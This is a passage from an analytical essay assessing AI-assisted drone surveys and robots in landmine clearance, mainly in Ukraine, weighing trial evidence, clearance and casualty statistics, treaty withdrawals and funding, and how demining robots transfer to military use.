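This comparison is weak evidence of what the software caused. Survey teams have most reason to take and analyse photographs where they already suspect mines, so SpotlightAI may have appeared productive because staff used it on the most contaminated land. Safe Pro supplied the usage data, which can count the same land twice if a clearance team photographs it again later. For September 2024, the data include more hazardous land than NPA surveyed in total that month. In the data up to October 2025, SpotlightAI had made detections in 5,250 hectares of confirmed hazardous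 land, slightly more than the roughly 5,100 hectares that NPA reports finding by all methods since 2022. NPA also kept no record of hours per task during the period, so Htut could not tell whether surveys had become faster.

He then ran a small trial from 1 August to 8 September 2025. Two teams worked for almost the same number of hours in the same region, in villages that NPA assigned at random. One team used SpotlightAI and the other searched its photographs by eye. Htut calls it a quasi-experiment because the teams never surveyed the same village.

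| Measure | Team without AI | Team with SpotlightAI |
|---|---|---|
| Total person-hours | 323.5 | 326 |
| Sites or villages covered | 11 | 4 |
| Land covered (square metres) | 1,090,000 | 800,400 |
| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2 | 2 |
| Total size of those areas (square metres) | 18,655 | 39,072 |
| Hazardous land confirmed per person-hour (square metres) | 57.7 | 119.9 |
| Share of the land covered that was confirmed hazardous | 1.71% | 4.88% |
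| Explosive items found on call-outs | 23 in 13 call-outs | 31 in 4 call-outs |
| Person-hours flying drones | 13.5 | 27 |
| Person-hours analysing photographs | 44.5 | 46 |

Htut measures efficiency by the hazardous land confirmed per person-hour, which was 108 per cent higher with SpotlightAI. He measures accuracy by the share of land confirmed as hazardous, which was 2.85 times as high. But both measures would also rise if one team was assigned a village with a bigger minefield. Each team found only two hazardous areas, so a single large one could account for the whole difference. A larger area isn't necessarily a better result either, since Htut explains that accurate surveys let teams draw tighter boundaries. Measuring accuracy properly would require comparing the maps with the mines that deminers later dug up.

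The survey as a whole was no faster with SpotlightAI. Each team needed about 162 or 163 person-hours per hazardous area, and the team with the software covered about 27 per cent less land per hour. It also spent slightly longer analysing photographs, at 46 hours against 44.5, but it had flown its drone for twice as long. Its analysis therefore took about 1.7 hours for each hour of flying, compared with 3.3 for the other team. If twice the flying produced twice as many photographs, the software may well have made analysing them roughly twice as fast. This is the only task it seems to have sped up, and it took only about a seventh of either team's time, so even a program that did it instantly would save no more than that.

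These results are far below those Safe Pro advertised. In November 2025 the company and NPA announced preliminary findings in Safe Pro Group's *Safe Pro’s Artificial Intelligence Delivers 800+% Productivity Surge in Ukraine Demining Surveys*. The announcement reported 850 per cent more confirmed hazardous areas per hour, 550 per cent more suspicious items per hour and 300 per cent faster surveys. Its headline called the research independent, although Jasper Baur, a co-founder of Safe Pro's AI subsidiary, had presented it jointly with Htut.

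The announcement drew on about 200 hectares of survey data, and the two teams in the trial covered 189 hectares between them, so the announcement probably describes much the same work. In Htut's finished study, the teams found equal numbers of hazardous areas in almost equal time. The team with SpotlightAI found about 34 per cent more items per hour, but Htut saw no gain in speed. The study does not support the 800 per cent figure. It did find a doubling in the hazardous land mapped per hour, but the trial was too small to show why. Htut says that he did not establish a cause and that future studies need larger samples.

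### Detection on unfamiliar ground

Software that finds mines well in one place may do badly in another. Baur and his colleagues had already found this problem with the PFM-1, a small plastic mine that resembles a butterfly. Their detector scored 99.3 per cent on images that partly overlapped with its training data and 71.5 per cent on entirely new images, according to *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026).

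Lekhak and colleagues studied the same problem on a larger scale. They trained 35 versions of detection software on colour photographs, taken in Italy, of two kinds of imitation mine. They tested each version on new photographs from Italy and on photographs from the United States, where the terrain, camera angle and look of the targets were different. The most useful measure here is recall, the share of the mines present that the software finds.

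All 35 versions scored lower overall on the American photographs than on the Italian ones. YOLOv12-Small, which had the best overall score in Italy, found 84.7 per cent of the mines there but only 39.7 per cent in the United States. RF-DETR-Large, a slower version, held up best, falling from 80.5 to 67.5 per cent. Bigger models did not reliably do better. The tests can't show how much of the loss came from the change of scenery rather than the other differences.

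Bad data caused part of the failure in earlier tests. The original dataset had the names of the two mines swapped in the American photographs, and fixing this raised the average score of one family of detectors by about 25 percentage points. Lekhak and colleagues also corrected thousands of missing or badly placed labels. A large gap between the two countries remained, and they conclude that colour-camera detection can help decide where to look but can't establish on its own that land is safe.

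A mine detection method can score well on one measure and still produce many false alarms. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) used hyperspectral drone images with 272 bands of light. The matched filter, a standard method, scored 0.994 out of 1 on a common measure, the chance that a method rates a random mine pixel as more suspicious than a random background pixel. But only 248 of the scene's nearly six million pixels belonged to the butterfly mines, so a method that wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of the background produces about 5,900 false pixels. The matched filter scored only 0.043 on average precision, a measure that penalises false alarms. Survey markers that the researchers had placed on the ground caused some of the worst false alarms.

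A small neural network did much better, with an average precision of 0.814 on a separate part of the scene. But the whole dataset had only seven butterfly mines, and just two were in that part.

### A field with 100 mines

Suppose a field contains 100 mines and a detector finds 95 per cent of them, leaving five in unknown locations. If the detector also raises 400 false alarms and a deminer spends 15 minutes on each, checking them takes 100 hours. The false alarms only add time to the clearance, but any of the five missed mines could still kill someone decades later.

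If the detector has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each mine, the chance that it finds all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding them all, it would need to detect about 99.95 per cent of mines. At the rates from the American photographs, YOLOv12-Small would miss about 60 of the 100 mines and RF-DETR-Large about 32.

A second search helps, but it often misses mines for the same reasons as the first. If tall grass hid five of 100 mines from a drone's camera on the first flight, it will probably hide them on the second. Two independent searches that each found 95 per cent of the mines would leave an average of only 0.25. A different kind of sensor is a better check, which is one reason to send people with metal detectors over ground that a drone has already photographed.

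Missed mines matter less at the survey stage if deminers later clear the whole field. A drone that finds 40 mines out of 100 has shown that the field is dangerous, and the deminers will look for the other 60. A false alarm can even be the worse mistake, because it may commit a team to months of clearance. Misses are most dangerous where there are few mines. If a field contains one mine and the software finds 70 per cent of mines, it will miss that one three times in ten. Unless someone has other evidence of the mine, a farmer may then get the field back with the mine still in it.

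The same problem limits how far AI can safely shrink the search area. Heslop says that AI and advanced scanning can reduce it from a football pitch to a goalkeeper's six-yard box. That would save a lot of digging, but it is safe only if the rest of the pitch has no mines.

### Trials and practice in Ukraine

The Guardian reported on 14 October 2026 that technology developed during the war was helping Ukraine find and remove mines, according to a Korean newspaper summary (이, *우크라 지뢰 제거에 드론·AI 투입…위험한 작업도 원격으로*, 2026). Ukraine had shown much of this equipment in June at a test centre in the Lviv region. About 350 people attended the two-day event, which brought together 22 clearance operators and more than 50 technology companies (UNDP, *UTTC Technology Week 2026 brings together Ukrainian and international innovators*, 2026). The machines ranged from small robots for towns to the 40-tonne ScanJack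 3500 (Euromaidan Press, *40-tonne machine and fleet of robots*, 2026).

On the first day of Ukraine's humanitarian demining exercise, teams had to choose their own equipment to survey two supposedly contaminated areas and determine their boundaries. The exercise also included the first live demonstration in which uncrewed systems alone searched a ruined building and removed the explosives. A drone with AI built a three-dimensional model of the building and marked the explosives on it, and a ground robot with an arm then cleared its own path and removed them, according to Odessa Journal's *Drones, robots and AI trialed in Ukraine’s humanitarian demining exercise* (2026).

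The demonstration is encouraging, since a ruined building is among the worst places to send a deminer. But "uncrewed" means only that nobody went inside, and operators may have controlled much of what the robots did. Neither UNDP nor the Odessa Journal reports how many explosives the robots missed or how often a person had to step in. Ukraine's deputy economy minister, Ihor Bezkaravainyi, said at the event that no single technology would determine the future of demining, and that a technology's effectiveness had to be proved in practice.

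HALO's experience gives a better idea of ordinary use. In 2024 it began a trial of AI on drone photographs with help from a $4 million package from Amazon's cloud business, according to HALO Trust's *Artificial Intelligence to Help Accelerate Landmine Clearance* (2024). CISR's *Drones and Tech Revolutionizing Landmine Clearance* (2025) reports that HALO's drones flew for more than 85,800 minutes over Ukraine that year and its teams identified over 11,000 hazards, but that AI was still less accurate than people. At a competition in Kyiv in July 2025, about 50 participants trained software on some 30,000 images, including real ones from HALO's operations, according to UNDP's *AI for demining* (2025).

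Reuters reported that HALO's own system had reached about 70 per cent accuracy by April 2026. That could mean that it found 70 per cent of the mines or that 70 per cent of its alarms were correct, and the consequences for a farmer would be very different. HALO's head of research, Matt Abercrombie, says the software recognises mines in a fraction of the time a person would take. In the NPA trial, too, searching photographs was the task most likely to have become faster.

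HALO hopes to triple the speed of clearance and is working towards fully autonomous clearance vehicles (Geo Week News, 2026). Faster photo analysis alone won't triple the speed, because survey takes hours or days and clearance can take years. But it could still save a lot of clearance time if better maps spare deminers from searching empty ground. In *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age*, Hewitson and Timtchenko (2026) also expect the breakthrough to come from better information, not necessarily from machines that remove explosives faster than people can.

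## How much mine clearance achieves while new mines are laid

Deminers worldwide cleared 162.88 square kilometres of mined land and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) by MAG, a clearance charity. The figures come from Mine Action Review, a yearly study by a group of charities. Mines and other leftover explosives killed at least 1,955 people and injured 4,930 that year (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Mørkt år for minerydding*, 2026). Casualties totalled 6,929, about 84 per cent of them civilians (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). Half of the civilian casualties whose age was recorded were children (Arab News, *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*, 2026).

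These totals can't be compared directly. The casualties include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, while the 115,453 are all anti-personnel mines. The clearance and the casualties were also mostly in different places. Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for 81 per cent of the land cleared, but half of the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602). The army and its opponents are both still laying mines in Myanmar, so large-scale clearance there would be hard even with unlimited money.

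Mine clearance has been declining. Deminers destroyed 192,563 anti-personnel mines in 2023, 21,193 fewer than in 2022 (Counter-IED Report's *Historic mine ban treaty at risk as clearance rates plummet*). The 2025 total was 46 per cent below the 2022 total. The area cleared fell by 26 per cent in 2024, largely because Cambodia cleared less (MAG's *2025 Clearing the Mines report out now*, 2025), and by another 7 per cent in 2025. Drones and AI came into wider use during these years. They may have helped, but not enough to make up for ordinary setbacks elsewhere.

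### How much of this the machines did

These annual totals don't separate the work of robots or AI from that of people. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* attributes the country's increase in clearance in 2025 to more staff, more machines, more drones and better remote sensing. UN in Ukraine's *Clearing the path for the future* credits "innovations, expertise, and more effective coordination" for a $2.2 billion fall in the estimated cost of demining the country. Neither publication breaks down how much each factor contributed.

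Ukraine made one of its largest changes without new machines, by relaxing its rules on cancellation, which means taking land off the list of suspected minefields after a survey. It cancelled 24.09 square kilometres of suspected anti-personnel minefield in 2025, after cancelling none in recent years.

Even with better records, the share of clearance done by machines would be hard to define. In one Cambodian minefield in 2025, heavy machinery went in ahead of APOPO's rats. If a machine makes the ground passable, a rat smells the explosive and a person digs it up, there is no sensible way to divide the credit among them. It makes more sense to ask how much longer the field would have taken to clear without the machine. The Norwegian People's Aid trial described earlier came closest to measuring that, but it was too small. To answer the question well, operators would need to log hours and methods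 for every field and assign machines to some fields at random.

AI probably accounts for a small share of mine clearance for now. Most evidence of its use in the field comes from Ukraine, where humanitarian operators cleared only 2.07 square kilometres of anti-personnel minefield in 2024, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025). That was about 1 per cent of the world total. Remote-controlled flails and diggers may well account for a much larger share, but they use little AI.

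### Why Ukraine does not need 800 years

About 132,076 square kilometres of Ukraine were at risk of contamination in February 2026, almost a quarter of the country, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Landmines* (2026). The whole world clears 162.88 square kilometres in a year, and at that rate an area that size would take about 811 years to clear.

The division is correct, but the two figures measure different things. The land "at risk" is all land that might contain explosives, while the clearance total covers only mined land that deminers have searched and cleared. Most suspected land is released through surveys, without being cleared. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty released 1,114.82 square kilometres in 2024, 80 per cent of it through non-technical survey, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly report of the campaign against landmines.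 Released land is easily confused with cleared land, and Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) describes the whole area as "cleared".

Survey can proceed quickly, according to Ukraine's own figures. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the area at risk fell by about 6,400 square kilometres and the area the government considers safe rose by the same amount. That five-month change is nearly 40 times the area cleared worldwide in a year. Humanity & Inclusion's *Landmine use in Ukraine* (2026) points out that nobody has independently verified these figures. At that pace Ukraine would finish in under nine years, but this is too optimistic because Russia occupies about 18 per cent of the country and the remaining land is likely to be harder to survey.

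The answer depends almost entirely on which area goes into the sum:

| Area of Ukraine | Square kilometres | Years of clearance at the world's 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| All land at risk, February 2026 | 132,076 | 811 |
| 5 per cent of that land | 6,604 | 41 |
| A front line 1,200 km long and 5 km deep | 6,000 | 37 |
| Land identified as containing or possibly containing anti-personnel mines, end of 2024 | 76.72 | 0.5 |

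The 5 per cent figure comes from surveys by Norwegian People's Aid. Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026) gives the dimensions of the front line and places the vast majority of the contamination inside it. The figure in the bottom row is far too low, because more than 105,000 square kilometres had not yet been surveyed at the time.

The two middle rows are more realistic, though their agreement is partly coincidence. Norwegian People's Aid could not survey the front, which moves. Ukraine has also reported up to three mines per square metre in places, which would slow any team. Still, about 40 years of clearance at the whole world's current rate is a better guide than 800, and Ukraine could shorten it by adding deminers and machines.

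### Ukraine's totals and the lower ones

Ukraine's defence ministry reported that its units cleared 367 square kilometres of farmland in 2025. According to Euromaidan Press, it also reported clearing about 663 square kilometres (66,267 hectares) of liberated territory. Each figure is more than double Mine Action Review's total for land cleared worldwide.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each side counts as clearance. The clearest evidence concerns cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The government recorded clearing 41.40 square kilometres of land with suspected or confirmed cluster munitions in 2025, but 38.40 of those turned out to contain none. Mine Action Review therefore used the 4.19 square kilometres that international charities reported. If the farmland was counted the same way, army units checked most of it and found it empty.

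The lower counts are also incomplete. Mine Action Review's figure of 2.07 square kilometres cleared in 2024 excludes clearance by the defence ministry and the state emergency service. Humanitarian operators accounted for only 457 of the 14,142 anti-personnel mines Ukraine destroyed that year, so their figures alone omit about 97 per cent of the total.

Farmers benefit both when mines are removed and when a suspected field is found to have none, because nobody dares to plough a field that might be mined. But the government's area totals include both kinds of work, so they are unsuitable for estimating how many mines robots remove. In the cluster-munition data, the area "cleared" was about 14 times the area that contained any of the munitions.

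### Mines that arrive by drone

Mine-laying has changed at least as quickly as mine clearance. In June 2025, Human Rights Watch reported that Russian forces were fitting commercial quadcopters with devices to drop small "butterfly" mines around the city of Kherson. Mine Action Review notes that the investigators had analysed more than 80 photographs and videos. According to de Bray, people near the front also 3D-print simple mine casings, fill them with explosive and drop them from drones.

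Mines dropped from the air can land on fields that deminers have already cleared or surveyed, forcing them to start again. Drones also make it harder for deminers to reach minefields. Ukraine bars non-government operators from working within 20 kilometres of the front, and by April 2026 officials were advising them to stay at least 30 kilometres away because of attack drones. The extra 10 kilometres cover roughly 12,000 square kilometres along a 1,200-kilometre front.

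The design of other mines makes them dangerous to clear, which is a strong reason to send a robot instead of a person. The Russian POM-3, which falls from a rocket by parachute, has a sensor that detects the vibration of footsteps and can reportedly tell people from animals. Deminers have to destroy it with remote equipment, which is expensive. In regions such as Mykolaiv and Kharkiv, the HALO Trust found vibration-sensing mines, or magnetic ones that a metal detector can set off, in more than 70 per cent of the minefields and battle areas it assessed.

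The POM-3 also weakens the case that mines are too simple to be autonomous weapons. Unlike a pressure plate, its sensor selects targets, if crudely, because it sets off the mine for a person but not for a cow, although it can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

Paul Heslop of UNMAS said in April 2026 that since 2015 "there is more contamination being created each day than is being cleared". He has decades of experience in clearance, and the wars since 2015 make his claim plausible, but nobody can measure it directly, because surveyors can't enter a minefield while armies are fighting over it. The claim is also about the world as a whole, where a few large wars can outweigh progress in many countries. In 2024 more than half of the affected treaty members reduced their contamination, and Croatia has since declared itself free of known mines.

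Even if Heslop is right, clearance may be doing a great deal of good. A village that can farm again benefits, even when new mines are being laid at a front line elsewhere. His statement bears more on whether clearance robots will make mines a minor problem, and at present rates they won't.

### Countries leaving the treaty

Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all left the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect in 2026, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). They were the first countries to leave. All five are on or near Russia's border, and they cited the "security situation in our region". Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, so members that might have to fight Russia would be giving up a weapon that their most likely attacker keeps. Minefields can slow an invasion, and the delay may save the lives of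 soldiers and civilians.

Critics reply that, whatever the benefit, the countries would still be dealing with the mines long after the war. Mark Hiznay, an arms researcher, said that if these states use mines, clearing the land and helping the victims could take decades and enormous resources (Common Dreams, 2025). Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, called on governments to prevent further withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty.

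This reply doesn't address whether mines would help to stop an invasion. A government could accept everything Hiznay said and still want mines if it thought an invasion likely and mines effective against it. The disagreement is partly about those two judgements. Withdrawing from the treaty also doesn't have to mean laying mines. If the five countries stockpile mines but never use them, the main harm is to the treaty's authority, since other members may find it easier to leave too.

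In July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation, arguing that it could set aside certain obligations while fighting an international war (UN News, 2025). Mine Action Review considers the suspension legally void. A fundamental change of circumstances can sometimes justify suspending a treaty, but this treaty's drafters expected that members might go to war. The treaty also prevents a withdrawal from taking effect until any war the country is fighting has ended. In December 2025 the other members affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension.

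Mine Action Review calls Ukraine's use of mines the most serious violation in the treaty's history, but stresses that Russia's use is far greater. In late 2024 the United States announced two shipments of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. An American official described them as "non-persistent", meaning they destroy or deactivate themselves within days or weeks. If they work as intended, they should leave civilians in far less danger after the war, but the treaty still bans them.

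### Funding and the three-dollar mine

Governments spent $1.07 billion in 2024 on mine action, which includes clearing mines, warning people about them and helping survivors. Foreign aid made up $761 million of this, 5 per cent less aid than the year before. Ukraine received $252.4 million, a third of the aid.

The United States gave 26 per cent of the aid in 2024, even after cutting its contribution by more than a third, according to the development magazine D+C. In early 2025 it froze its funding, which stalled some programmes and ended others (ICBL, 2025). American support for demining in Cambodia has since restarted. But *Donor fatigue guts demining in Asia, as active conflicts draw away funding* (Ghosal, Cheang and Delgado, 2026) reports that donors have been moving money from Cambodia to places with current or recent wars, and that higher defence spending leaves less for aid. In October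 2026, Letman (2026) warned in *Trump’s Anti-DEI Agenda Threatens to Slash Land Mine Disposal Efforts Globally* that an expanded US rule restricting what aid groups may do could disrupt clearance again.

The economic case for spending more is strong, at least in Ukraine. Humanity & Inclusion's *Report exposes landmine toll on Ukraine's future* (2025) estimates the annual cost of contamination at $11.2 billion and the total cost of demining at $29.8 billion. If demining recovered the whole annual loss, it would pay for itself in under three years. Some of the land is occupied or under fire, so demining would not recover the whole loss soon, but it could recover much less and still be worthwhile.

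Laying mines is much cheaper than clearing them. In the 1990s, UN publications put the price of a mine at as little as $3 and the cost of removing one at $300 to $1,000, and campaigners have often made this comparison since. But there is no standard cost of removing a mine, because the cost depends mainly on how much ground deminers have to search.

The cost of removing each mine depends on how many the land contains. Clearing farmland under Ukraine's compensation scheme cost an average of 59,000 hryvnias per hectare in March 2026, or roughly $1,400 (*Demining Ukraine's Farmland*). If a hectare contains one mine, removing it costs $1,400. At the 2025 world average of about seven anti-personnel mines per hectare cleared, the cost is about $200 per mine. If the hectare contains no mines, the farmer still benefits, but a cost per mine can't be calculated. Dividing all the foreign aid for clearance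 in 2024 by the number of mines destroyed gives a different figure, about $4,400 per mine.

A better survey can make demining look worse by some measures. If drones let a team skip fields without mines, the average hectare it clears may take longer and cost more, even as the total cost falls.

### Estimating the casualties averted

The number of mines destroyed would be more informative if someone knew how many people those mines would have hurt. In principle, one could estimate this by multiplying the number of mines by each one's yearly chance of injuring someone and by the number of years it would have stayed dangerous. If the chance is one in 1,000 and the period is 20 years, the 115,453 mines destroyed in 2025 would have caused about 2,300 casualties. If the chance is one in 10,000, they would have caused about 230. Either chance could be realistic, and it must vary enormously between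 a mine on the path to a school and one in an abandoned trench.

An estimate based on the number of people at risk avoids having to guess this number. *New Data Shows Thousands of Civilians Killed and Injured by Landmines*, from Norwegian People's Aid, reports that nearly 19 million Syrians live within 1.5 kilometres of contaminated land. Syria recorded 1,602 casualties in 2025, or about eight for every 100,000 people living that close. Removing the danger around 100,000 typical residents would therefore prevent roughly eight casualties a year. This is a rough average, because a shepherd is in much more danger than an office worker in the same town.

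Syria also shows why comparing casualties before and after clearance can be very misleading. Its casualties rose by more than 50 per cent in 2025, largely because people were returning home to areas that already contained explosives. If deminers had cleared some of that land just before the rise, a simple comparison might have suggested that clearance was causing accidents.

A more reliable study would compare villages that deminers cleared early with similar villages still waiting. It would need dated maps of the cleared land, the location of every accident, and records of how many people lived there and used the fields. It would also have to allow for deminers often starting where accidents are most frequent, because accidents there might have fallen anyway as people learned which fields to avoid. Warnings can spread widely. Heslop described an Afghan programme that aimed to reach 200,000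 people and reached more than five million, thanks partly to modern communications.

The casualty records are incomplete as well. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data* (2026) covered 40 countries, and the Monitor expected to revise the figures as more reports came in. Accidents are probably hardest to record during a war, which makes the missing records a bigger problem than if they were equally common everywhere.

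People would eventually have cleared many of the same fields without robots, so for those fields an estimate of the robots' contribution should count only the casualties prevented by clearing them sooner. Suppose a mined field causes an average of one casualty every ten years, and a robot allows deminers to clear it two years sooner. The robot then prevents an average of 0.2 casualties, or 200 across 1,000 such fields. If the money for the robots could have paid for more deminers instead, the estimate should subtract the casualties those deminers would have prevented.

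Robots can also protect deminers, even if they clear land no faster. En Poy, who works for a Cambodian demining group, lost an arm and an eye to a mine while tending cattle. A second mine later wounded him and killed three of his colleagues. Using a remote-controlled machine in their place could have saved those three lives.

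## Technology that serves both mine clearance and combat

A robot that keeps deminers out of a minefield can also keep soldiers out of a firefight, and much of the hardware may be the same. If work on clearance robots improves weapons, the resulting harm counts against the good that clearance does. How much harm to count depends on what weapons makers take from clearance work and whether they could easily have found it elsewhere.

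Some technology certainly passes from civilian projects to military ones. In *Dual use security robotics*, De Cubber, Le Flécher and colleagues trace three European military projects back to civilian work. AIDED, which finds mines and roadside bombs for armies, builds on parts of a humanitarian demining project called TIRAMISU. iMUGS, whose robots delivered ammunition to Belgian troops in a mock urban battle, builds on a search-and-rescue project called ICARUS. CUGS, which is developing combat vehicles, also draws partly on ICARUS for its methods of judging rough ground. The premise that protective work does not strengthen weapons is therefore not strictly true, though it could still be nearly true.

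### A mine-clearing robot in seven parts

A hypothetical ground robot drives over a suspect field, finds mines with several detectors and places a charge beside each one. The table shows how easily each of its parts would transfer to a weapon that attacks people or vehicles, and what the weapon would still lack.

| Part | Transfer to a weapon | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis | Easy | The weapon itself, and a vehicle that is harder to see and to break |
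| Navigation | Partial | Fast driving over unknown ground, without satellite signals |
| Radio link | Easy | Resistance to jamming and hacking |
| Sensors | Easy for cameras, very poor for mine detectors | A way to find targets at a distance |
| Recognition software | Partial | Retraining on people or vehicles, and a way to tell soldiers from civilians |
| Training data | Very poor | Labelled images of the new targets |
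| Arm | Limited | Little, for placing a charge; most weapons have no use for an arm |

A chassis that can carry a heavy detector across a ploughed field can usually carry a gun. But armies want more from a robot than civilians do. De Cubber and colleagues mention the ability to cross rough terrain, a small radio signature and better protection against hacking. They also advise military designers to avoid satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam, and laser scanners, which an enemy can easily detect.

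Navigation is a less clear-cut case. A clearance robot works slowly in lanes and must cover the whole field, while a combat robot has to cross unfamiliar ground quickly and can ignore most of it. But both need to judge whether a ditch will stop them. In November 2026 a Ukrainian unit showed a ground robot that had driven almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, along a route that troops had scanned beforehand (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). Similar software could guide a robot carrying a machine gun to the front as easily as one carrying water, though it would not choose whom to shoot.

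Metal detectors and ground-penetrating radar work only at very short range, so they are nearly useless for attacking anyone. Part of the recognition software could be reused in combat. A program trained on mines can't recognise a person, but the code that processes the photographs, attaches coordinates and draws the map works for almost any object. The mine photographs are of little use to someone building an attack drone. Researchers have already published large collections of drone images with people and vehicles labelled, which are a much better place to start.

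The parts that transfer most easily to weapons are ordinary ones that a weapons maker can buy from many suppliers. The specialised parts built to find mines are bad at finding people, but very good at helping an army cross a minefield.

### Opening a lane for an attack

Military breaching is faster than humanitarian clearance and tolerates more missed mines, as De Cubber and colleagues point out. It also covers a much smaller area. Suppose an army wants a lane four metres wide through a minefield one kilometre wide and 300 metres deep. The lane covers 1,200 square metres, or 0.4 per cent of the field, and a flail working at 4,000 square metres an hour could beat it in 18 minutes. Beating the whole field would take 75 hours, and a humanitarian team would then have to search it. If the lane contained ten mines and the flail dealt with nine, the remaining risk would be unacceptable for a farmer,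 but a commander might still send vehicles through, because waiting in front of a minefield under artillery fire could kill more people than the last mine.

Adapting humanitarian technology for breaching partly means making it faster. TIRAMISU first narrowed down the dangerous area and then searched it closely. AIDED does both jobs at the same time, using two ground robots and a drone that carry different detectors. De Cubber and colleagues describe the change as an adaptation to the military's need for speed.

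A robot that opens a lane through a minefield saves engineers from having to go first. If it works quickly, it also helps the attacker, because defenders use mines to hold attackers in place while firing on them. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) presents Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi as a glimpse of battles in which ground robots get through enemy lines and clear the way for infantry. Ukraine has good reason to want this capability, since much of the ground it would attack is its own occupied territory.

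Finland and the Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty because they might want mines to slow a Russian invasion. If Russia had the same ability to breach minefields with robots, those mines would be less useful to them but just as dangerous to civilians afterwards.

### TALON, SWORDS and Dallas

The standard example of a protective robot turned into a weapon is SWORDS. Foster-Miller, an American engineering company, built it from TALON, a small tracked robot that soldiers used for bomb disposal. SWORDS could carry a machine gun, a grenade launcher or an anti-tank rocket launcher, according to Homan, in *Will the human disappear in future warfare?* Homan, a retired Dutch general, calls it the first armed uncrewed ground vehicle and dates its arrival in Iraq to 2007. (The Soviet Union had used radio-controlled tanks against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, so "first" is generous.)

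SWORDS was not an autonomous weapon, because a human operator had to fire its weapons. It got its body and remote control from TALON, which could not select targets either. The US Army reportedly sent only three to Iraq and never bought them in large numbers.

SWORDS shows that an army can arm a bomb-disposal robot without building a new vehicle. It is weaker evidence about humanitarian clearance, because the technology passed from one military use to another. The US military was already buying robots like TALON to protect its own troops, and the Army would have had one to arm even if charities had never cleared mines.

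Dallas police turned a bomb-disposal robot into a weapon with even less engineering. In July 2016, a gunman killed five police officers in the city. After negotiations failed, the police used a remote-controlled robot they already owned to kill him with an explosive. People made every decision in the operation. It was apparently the first time that American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot.

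The Dallas case is a good reason to doubt that designers can ensure a protective robot is only ever used for protection, since a machine that handles explosives can also deliver them. Whether such a robot is used to kill depends mostly on its owner's policy. In late 2022 San Francisco's board of supervisors voted to let police use robots for lethal force in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests, with no change to the robots themselves.

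Police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman without an officer having to approach him. Robots are sent to bombs for the same reason, to keep people at a distance. Police have plenty of other ways to kill an armed suspect, so the Dallas case doesn't make every bomb-disposal robot a significant addition to the world's weapons.

### Ukraine's shared vehicles

This sharing of technology has become routine in Ukraine. Its ground robots carried out 25,143 missions in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) makes clear that the Defence Ministry's figures cover supply runs and evacuations of the wounded, so they are not a count of robot attacks.

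The robots are also used in combat. For an assault, soldiers add a turret to a ground robot and operate it remotely. UNITED24 Media lists both mine clearance and mine laying as combat missions. In October 2026, Ukrainian forces showed another robot stringing wire obstacles in the open, a job that would otherwise expose military engineers to attack. *Ukraine sends ground robot to string wire obstacles in open* (Mukhina, 2026) calls this job one of the deadliest at the front. Robots can lay mines in place of soldiers, but deminers may still have to clear those mines twenty years later.

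Combat is still a small part of ground robots' work. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2 per cent are combat, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). If the whole army had the same mix, the 25,143 supply and evacuation missions in August would imply roughly 530 combat tasks that month. UNITED24 Media reports only "dozens" of assaults so far. Either the brigade uses robots for combat more than most units do, or it counts much more than assaults as combat.

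Bidochko argues that the fleet mainly replaces labour and does little to make the army more lethal. That fairly describes the robots' daily work, but the supplies they carry include ammunition, which troops need to keep fighting. A delivery can protect the soldier who would have carried the load and also help kill enemy soldiers.

The armed missions are becoming more ambitious. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat landed a robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it fired at targets using a remotely operated machine gun with AI-assisted targeting. In November, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with no soldiers alongside, and Russian drones defeated the attack. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) expects the failure to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

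Demining contributed little to the development of these robots. The Khartiia Brigade, one of the first units to use them, tried in 2022 to deliver explosives with remote-controlled toy cars, but gave up because aerial drones did it better. It returned to the idea in 2024 because Russian drones were destroying its supply vehicles. According to *The Evolution of Ground Drones* (Hill, 2026), volunteers built the early machines in their garages, and the machines had no cameras, so operators needed an aerial drone overhead to see. The brigade used the robots to carry supplies that summer and for its first evacuation that autumn. By the end of the year, it had carried out what Bidochko describes as Ukraine's first fully robotic operation.

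The protective missions helped the armed ones mostly by providing scale. Supply and evacuation justified training thousands of operators and building factories for the vehicles. Once an army has those, arming one more robot costs little more than the turret. This is probably the largest transfer from protective robots to weapons anywhere, but it comes from wartime supply and evacuation, not from clearing mines from farmland.

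### Software for charities and armies

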